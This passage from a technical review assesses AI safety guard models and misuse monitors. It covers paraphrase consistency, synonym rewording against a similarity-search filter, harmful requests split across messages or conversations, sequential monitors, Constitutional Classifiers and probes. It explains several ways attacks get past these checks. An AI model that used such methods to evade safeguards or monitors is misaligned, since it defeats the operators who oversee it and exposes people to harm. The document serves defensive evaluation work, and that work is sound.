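The choice of training target strongly affects the guards' accuracy. Suppose five versions score 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.90. The average is 0.39, but the two high scores look like exceptions, and a cautious operator wouldn't want them to raise the target. The method detects this skew and uses the score a quarter of the way up the list, 0.15. If a few versions score unusually low, it uses the score three quarters of the way up. Training towards the average also reduced flips, but it made the guards less accurate because it pushed their scores towards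 "safe".

The next table compares the guards before and after training. The flip rate is the average across three groups of answers (those the guard had classified as safe with high confidence, as unsafe with high confidence, or with low confidence). Accuracy is measured on a separate set of answers that people had labelled.

| Guard model | Flip rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 45% → 25% | 72.5% → 74.5% |
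| Llama Guard 3 1B | 51% → 18% | 68.7% → 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 28% → 9% | 80.8% → 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 28% → 15% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 30% → 16% | 47.7% → 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35% → 7% | 48.0% → 49.1% |

The training makes the guards clearly more consistent but only slightly more accurate. Accuracy rises by an average of 1.6 percentage points, which the paper reports as a relative gain of about 2.5%. After training, ShieldGemma 2B gives much the same verdict however an answer is worded, but about half of its verdicts are wrong.

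A guard model can also become consistent by giving similar scores to texts that differ in meaning. After training, Llama Guard 3 8B gave the harmless rewording "Prevent any unauthorized access" a safety score of 0.44, which was a false alarm.

The paper tested unfamiliar wording by having answers rewritten as Shakespeare, legal prose, melodrama and pirate talk. After training, all six guards changed their label on fewer of the answers confidently labeled unsafe. But three of them changed it on more of the answers confidently labeled safe, and for Granite Guardian 8B that share rose from 19% to 27%. The paper's claim that the improvement carries over to new styles is true for missed harm but only partly true for false alarms.

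*Guarding the Meaning* also reports that temperature scaling, a simpler adjustment, cut ShieldGemma's flips among uncertain answers from 50% to 3%. The figure fell only because answers moved between the confidence groups. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of each score by a constant, which moves scores closer to 0.5 or further away but never across it. No verdict changes, so the total number of flips stays the same, according to the paper's appendix.

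### Rewording against a similarity search

A filter can also compare each new prompt with known harmful ones. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first searches a collection of about 2,400 prompts for the closest matches and blocks the new prompt if it is too similar. Otherwise, a language model compares the prompt with written summaries of known methods for getting around a chatbot's rules. The system then checks the chatbot's answer separately.

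Rewording a prompt should help it get past the search, because it lowers the similarity. To test this, Chang and colleagues had a language model replace words with synonyms in 1,440 harmful prompts, stopping when the search no longer matched a prompt or after a fixed number of attempts.

| Stage | Original prompts | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Got past the similarity search | Not reported | 16.1% |
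| Got past both input checks | 6.9% | 3.3% |
| Produced a harmful answer | 4.9% | 1.4% |

The rewording got 232 prompts past the search, but the second check caught 184 of them. Overall, the reworded prompts did worse than the originals. Chang and colleagues suggest that the synonyms damaged whatever made the prompts work. The figures support this, because about 71% of the original prompts that passed both input checks produced a harmful answer, compared with 42% of the reworded ones. The rewording had probably made some of the prompts harmless.

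This is good evidence for combining two different checks, since a change that defeats one may not affect the other. It is weaker evidence that the whole system resists rewording, because the synonyms were chosen only to defeat the search. Someone who adjusted the wording to defeat both checks might succeed much more often.

### Judges, training and written policies

Researchers disagree about how best to detect reworded toxic text. They have proposed using larger language models as judges, training classifiers on paraphrases, and giving the classifier a written policy. The published figures don't show which works best, because they cover different texts and different kinds of harm.

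The evidence is mixed on whether larger models, by understanding more, are better at recognising polite insults and leaving quotations alone. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested general-purpose and specialised moderation models on reclaimed slurs and found no consistent advantage for either. WildGuard, a specialised guard, flagged every reclaimed example, but the general-purpose GPT-4o was only slightly better than OpenAI's moderation service. Even the models that recognised reclaimed use fairly well still tended to score it as hateful.

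False alarms are a serious problem. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's verdicts on chatbot conversations with those of human experts at the gaming platform Roblox. GPT-4o caught 90% of the violations and wrongly flagged 9% of the harmless conversations. If these rates held on a forum with 100 toxic comments and 900 harmless ones, it would flag about 90 of the toxic comments and 84 of the harmless ones.

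GuardrailAgent also adds delay, taking 6.8 seconds to check a prompt and another 3.6 seconds to check the answer. A prompt that goes through both checks costs about $0.009. In its main test, GuardrailAgent caught 93% of harmful prompts at the input stage, compared with 68% for Llama Guard 4, but it flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.1%. At those rates, a service with a million harmless prompts a day would get 16,000 false alarms instead of 1,000. One wrongly flagged prompt asked for a day's sightseeing in Rome, because the collection of prompts labelled harmful included a request for a travel itinerary.

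Polite insults don't look odd, so sending only odd-looking prompts to a larger, slower model works badly for them, although it saves time with encoded text. Sending only texts with uncertain scores doesn't solve the problem either, because a fast classifier may score a polite insult as clearly harmless. The larger model would have to process nearly every text to catch most polite insults.

Training on paraphrases avoids the delay, because the retrained guard needs the same amount of computation per text as before. It is the best choice of the three for a guard that is already accurate but inconsistent, such as Granite Guardian 8B. It can't correct a guard that misses every version of a hostile sentence, because the training target comes from the guard's own scores. ToxiGen's approach can, but it requires reliable labels.

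The right verdict also depends on the service, which a written policy can take into account. Nandwana and colleagues give the example of conversations about dating, which may be fine on a service for adults but not on one for children. Their guard model reads the operator's rules along with the text, so the operator can change the rules without retraining the model. They trained it on more than 384,000 examples with many different sets of rules so that it would learn to follow whichever set it received.

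This seems particularly useful for code words. Once moderators notice that "marigold" means a fool on their forum, they can add a sentence about it to the policy, including an exception for gardening that a word list couldn't make. A policy could also state whether sarcasm counts as an insult, which would help annotators agree. But Nandwana and colleagues' argument is about rules that differ between products, and a guard that follows new rules well might still miss a clever paraphrase.

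Policies also add computation. With a 1,000-token policy and a 20-token comment, the model processes 51 times as much text as it would for the comment alone, although software can avoid much of this work by storing its calculations for the policy and reusing them. Someone still has to notice each new code word before adding it to the policy, and by then the forum's members may have switched to another.

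## Harmful content spread over a long text or several messages

Dispersal spreads an insult over several windows or messages, so the parts are harmful only in combination. A polite paraphrase, by contrast, keeps the whole insult in one sentence.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a split request to a language model as one in which no single part is enough to achieve the harmful aim, but all the parts together are. A reader has almost no reason to suspect the aim from the latest message alone, but has good reason to after reading the earlier ones.

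### An insult in seven messages

Suppose a member of a group chat sends "You", "sing", "like", "a", "rusted", "garden" and "gate" as seven messages. A classifier that scores each message separately gives all seven low scores, so the highest score is also low.

The software could instead join the chat into one transcript and divide it into overlapping windows. If other members write 100 tokens between each word of the insult and the next, the insult spans 607 tokens. A 510-token window can't contain it, however much the windows overlap. Windows of 1,024 tokens must overlap by at least 606 tokens to guarantee that one of them contains all seven words.

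These words are too far apart to fit in one short window, so moving the window doesn't help as it can with a phrase cut at the window's edge.

When a sentence's seven words are spread over several messages, a longer window helps only if the classifier connects them. The words make up 0.7% of a 1,024-token window, so the surrounding text heavily dilutes them. The classifier also has to work out that one person wrote all seven, that they form a sentence, and that the messages in between don't belong to it.

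### Why scores for the parts aren't enough

A score for each part can't always express what the parts mean together. Suppose someone sends one of two opening messages, followed by either "fast" or "slow":

| Opening message | Followed by "fast" | Followed by "slow" |
|---|---|---|
| "Next to you, a snail is" | Insult | Harmless |
| "Next to a snail, you are" | Harmless | Insult |

Each of the four messages appears in one insult and one harmless sentence. If the software scores each message separately and keeps the highest score, it can flag an insult only by flagging one of its two messages. It will then also flag the harmless sentence that contains that message.

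Adding the scores doesn't work either. To flag both insults, the two scores in each must add up to more than the threshold *T*, so all four scores must total more than 2*T*. To pass both harmless sentences, the two scores in each must add up to at most *T*, so the same four scores must total at most 2*T*. No set of scores can meet both conditions, so the classifier has to read the two messages together.

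Each part of a real request that has been split up may contain only a faint trace of harm. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that three guard models classified about 97% of the parts of its split requests as harmless. At that rate, a classifier would flag at least one part in only about 17% of six-part requests, assuming its verdicts on the parts are independent.

To judge several messages as a whole, a classifier needs access to earlier messages and a rule for which ones belong together. Checking every combination isn't realistic. A chat with 1,000 messages contains 499,500 pairs, so a classifier that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless pairs would raise about 500 false alarms, and checking groups of three would add more.

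The obvious clues that harmful content has been split across messages are that they have the same author, the same topic and little time between them, but none of these is reliable. Someone can send half an insult on Monday and the rest on Friday, and most messages by one author on one topic are not parts of a split insult.

### A running judgement over the conversation

A sequential monitor is a classifier that classifies the conversation again after each new message. In 2025, Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed using small, inexpensive models for this in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*.

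Pramod and colleagues retested the idea in October 2026 on conversations between a user and an AI agent, a language model that can use tools such as email. They started with 582 harmful requests and 583 harmless ones, each in several parts. They also made versions of the harmful conversations with unrelated harmless requests between the parts.

The table gives results for five monitors. Detection rates are measured at thresholds where a monitor flags at most 10% of harmless conversations. A flag is "in time" if it comes after the agent first commits to something harmful but no later than the step that completes the harmful aim.

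| Monitor | What it reads | AUC | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single message | The agent's latest message | 90.4 | 78% | 33% |
| Sequential, with a prompt from the 2025 work | Everything from the user and the tools so far | 94.5 | 94% | 14% |
| Sequential, judging the overall aim | The whole conversation so far | 96.0 | 96% | 17% |
| Sequential, judging the agent's latest action | The whole conversation so far | 95.2 | 94% | 43% |
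| Extract and evaluate | Passages that a first model quotes from the conversation | 95.3 | 93% | 50% |

Memory clearly helped, but the single-message monitor still caught a surprising 78% of conversations whose parts were supposed to be harmless alone. This is probably because it judged the agent's messages, not the user's, and in many conversations the agent did something plainly harmful several requests before the end. These conversations aren't strictly examples of dispersal, so the test probably understates how much memory matters for cases like the seven-word insult.

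A false positive rate of 10% is also too high for most services. If 100 out of 100,000 conversations were harmful, the best monitor in the table would catch about 96 of them and flag up to 9,990 harmless ones.

The timing figures look poor mainly because the monitors flagged too early, often at a preparatory step. That may not be a mistake, since the 10% limit already restrains a monitor that flags innocent openings. The results for refusals are more worrying. Pramod and colleagues made versions of the conversations in which the agent refused the first harmful step. With most of the models they tried, the monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these versions, although the agent had done nothing wrong.

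The same Gemma 4 model wrote the agent's messages and the tools' output and served as the monitor for the figures in the table, so Pramod and colleagues repeated the main tests with other models. Both sequential monitors that read the whole conversation kept an AUC of at least 90 on divided requests, even with a two-billion-parameter model. This supports the 2025 claim that small models are good enough for monitoring.

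Detection depends on what a monitor looks for as well as how much it reads. On prompt injection, the monitor that judged the agent's latest action reached an AUC of 98.5, while the one that judged the overall aim scored 52, close to chance.

Rereading the whole conversation after each message takes a lot of computation. If a conversation has 20 messages of 100 tokens each, a classifier that reads each message once processes 2,000 tokens, while one that rereads everything processes 21,000. With 200 messages, the totals are 20,000 and about two million. Storing the calculations for earlier messages can save much of this work, as it can for a written policy, as long as those messages don't change.

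### Parts in separate conversations

A monitor that reads one conversation at a time can't connect parts of a harmful text that a user has spread over several conversations. To connect them, the operator has to keep a history for each account.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of choosing which of a user's messages to keep for checking. A rolling window keeps the latest messages, fewer than 100 in the paper's setup, so a long run of harmless messages pushes out the earlier ones. The paper's alternative is a buffer that keeps the most suspicious messages, however old they are. One classifier scores every message, the buffer stores up to 30 with the highest scores, and another classifier reads those together.

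Llama Guard 3 8B had an AUC of 60 when it classified the parts of divided requests one at a time. Training it on similar requests raised this to 76, and adding the buffer raised it only to 79. With Llama 3 70B, a much larger general-purpose model, the buffer raised the AUC from 71 to 86. The buffer only stores messages, and the larger model was probably better at relating them to each other.

The buffer chooses messages by their individual scores. This works if each part looks slightly suspicious, but any mildly rude remark would displace "You", "sing" and "like". Brown and colleagues found that false positives rose considerably when harmful users sent many harmless messages. The approach also assumes that the operator can tell which messages come from the same person.

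Keeping a history of each user's most suspicious messages also reduces privacy. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor a surveillance mechanism, and that description fits a system that keeps such a history better than a filter that discards each message after scoring it.

### Checking the model's answer

A language model often has to put the parts of a split request together before it can answer. For example, a user might scatter the seven words of "You sing like a rusted garden gate" across several messages and ask the model to join them. The model's answer would then contain the complete insult, which an ordinary toxicity classifier can judge without seeing the earlier messages.

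*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that checks both prompts and answers. The classifiers are named after a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what the model may and may not discuss. A language model uses these rules to write harmful and harmless examples to train the classifiers. In these experiments, the rules cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

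One classifier reads the prompt and another reads the answer as the model writes it. After each token, the output classifier gives a new score that predicts whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the score passes the threshold, the software stops the answer. Each score is based on the whole answer so far, so the classifier can connect parts that are far apart.

Sharma and colleagues measured each classifier's effect using a sample of prompts from people they had invited to attack the system. With only the model's own safety training, about 14% of the attacks succeeded. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut the remainder by about three quarters, to 0.5%.

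These figures cover many kinds of attack, with no separate figure for divided requests. They also come from a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for practical use. An improved version, with rules about chemical weapons, blocked more than 95% of the attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone. The improved version refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, about 19 in the sample of 5,000, and increased computation by 23.7%.

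An output check misses harm that is clear only when the answer is read with the prompt. For example, if a user and a model agree to call singing "gardening", then "Your gardening frightens the neighbours" is an insult about singing that looks harmless without the prompt. The check also fails if the user asks separate questions and combines the answers, because no single answer contains the harm. On a forum, where people read each other's messages directly, there is no model output to check.

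### Judging the prompt and the answer together

A classifier that reads both the prompt and the answer would have the context needed to interpret "gardening". In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced Anthropic's separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer in the context of the prompt. They also expected it to help with requests split into parts, because the parts often become recognisable once the model starts to assemble them.

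They compared four systems, with these results:

| System | Computation, relative to separate classifiers | Serious bypasses per million test queries | Ordinary queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

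A serious bypass is an attack that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers found 13 in 695,000 queries with the separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 with the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier appears to have halved the rate, but there were few bypasses to compare. If both systems were equally good and each query had the same chance of success, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about a quarter of the time. The case for reading both sides together therefore rests more on the reasoning behind it than on this test.

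The savings in computation are much more certain. In the third system, a small classifier reads everything and passes about 10% of the traffic to a larger one. The small classifier needs about a third as much computation as the larger one, so the total is about 43% (1/3 + 0.1) of what the larger one would need to read everything. More efficient models and software account for the rest of the saving. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces this kind of arrangement to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images.

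Many false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable, because a flag leads to a second check by the larger classifier, not to a refusal. But the larger classifier checks only what the small one flags, so the arrangement doesn't help if only the larger one can connect the parts of a divided request.

The fourth system starts with a probe, a simple formula that turns the protected model's internal values into a score while the model writes. The probe adds almost no computation because it reuses values the model has already computed. It may also be good at detecting harmful content that is spread out, because a model that combines the parts to answer should have some trace of the combined meaning in its internal values. Cunningham and colleagues didn't test this separately.

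The label used to train a probe applies to a whole exchange, but the exchange may be harmless until near the end. If every token counted equally, training would push the probe to score "You sing like" as partly harmful, because some sentences that begin this way are insults. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token in proportion to e^z, where *z* is the probe's raw value for "harmful" at that point, averaged over 16 tokens. If three positions have values of −3, −3 and 2, the third gets almost 99% of the weight. The probe can therefore give the opening a low score and still learn to flag the ending.

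The combined system in Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* refused 0.05% of ordinary queries in a month of traffic. The paper describes this as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, and puts the extra computation at about 1%. The drop is only about a third when compared with the separate classifiers in the paper's table, which refused 0.073%. Two other systems in the table refused even fewer queries than the combined system.

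Testers found no method that worked on all eight questions against the final system, but experts outside the test programme found such methods against the version with two exchange classifiers. Splitting requests can also make the answers worse. Under two attacks that split the request and disguised the answer, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and 49% with the other.

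All of this concerns weapons, which rarely come up in ordinary conversations. Rudeness, teasing and quoted insults are much more common, so a toxicity classifier with the same design would probably flag more harmless text. An exchange classifier also can't connect questions a user asks in separate conversations, so it doesn't replace a history for each account.

### When extra context changes the verdict

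All the defences that use memory give the classifier more to read, which can make its verdicts less stable. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* using retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents related to a question and adds them to the prompt. They gave five guard models 6,795 harmful prompts, first alone and then with five harmless passages from Wikipedia. Adding the passages should not have changed the verdicts.

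On average, 10.9% of the verdicts changed, ranging from 3% to 24% across models. Of these changes, 72% were from right to wrong, meaning the guard passed a prompt it had previously flagged. When the guards classified a model's answers instead, 8.4% of verdicts changed. She et al. checked 150 of those changes by hand and found that 64% were from right to wrong.

A single document was enough to cause most of the changes in verdict, and further documents added few, so the dilution described earlier can't be the whole explanation. The documents' subject wasn't decisive either, since random Wikipedia passages also changed verdicts.

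She and her colleagues suspect that guards associate encyclopaedic text with safe content. The results for harmless prompts give this some support. About 14% of the verdicts on these prompts changed, and in two thirds of those cases the guard stopped wrongly flagging the prompt. The documents evidently pushed verdicts towards "safe" whether or not the prompt was harmful.

A lower threshold might correct part of this shift, but not all of it, because roughly three in ten changes went the other way. Two other remedies did little. Letting the largest guard reason for longer reduced the changes by about 0.5 percentage points for prompts and 1.5 for answers. Telling the guards to ignore the documents reduced changes for three of the five when they checked prompts, but increased the proportion of changes that went from right to wrong for four of the five.

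The study is only indirect evidence about sequential monitors and exchange classifiers, because it used Wikipedia passages rather than earlier messages, and a classifier can't simply ignore a conversation whose parts it is supposed to connect. But an operator can easily run the same test on a conversation-level classifier by adding unrelated harmless messages before a text and counting how many verdicts change. This needs no human labels, because the added messages don't change what the text means.
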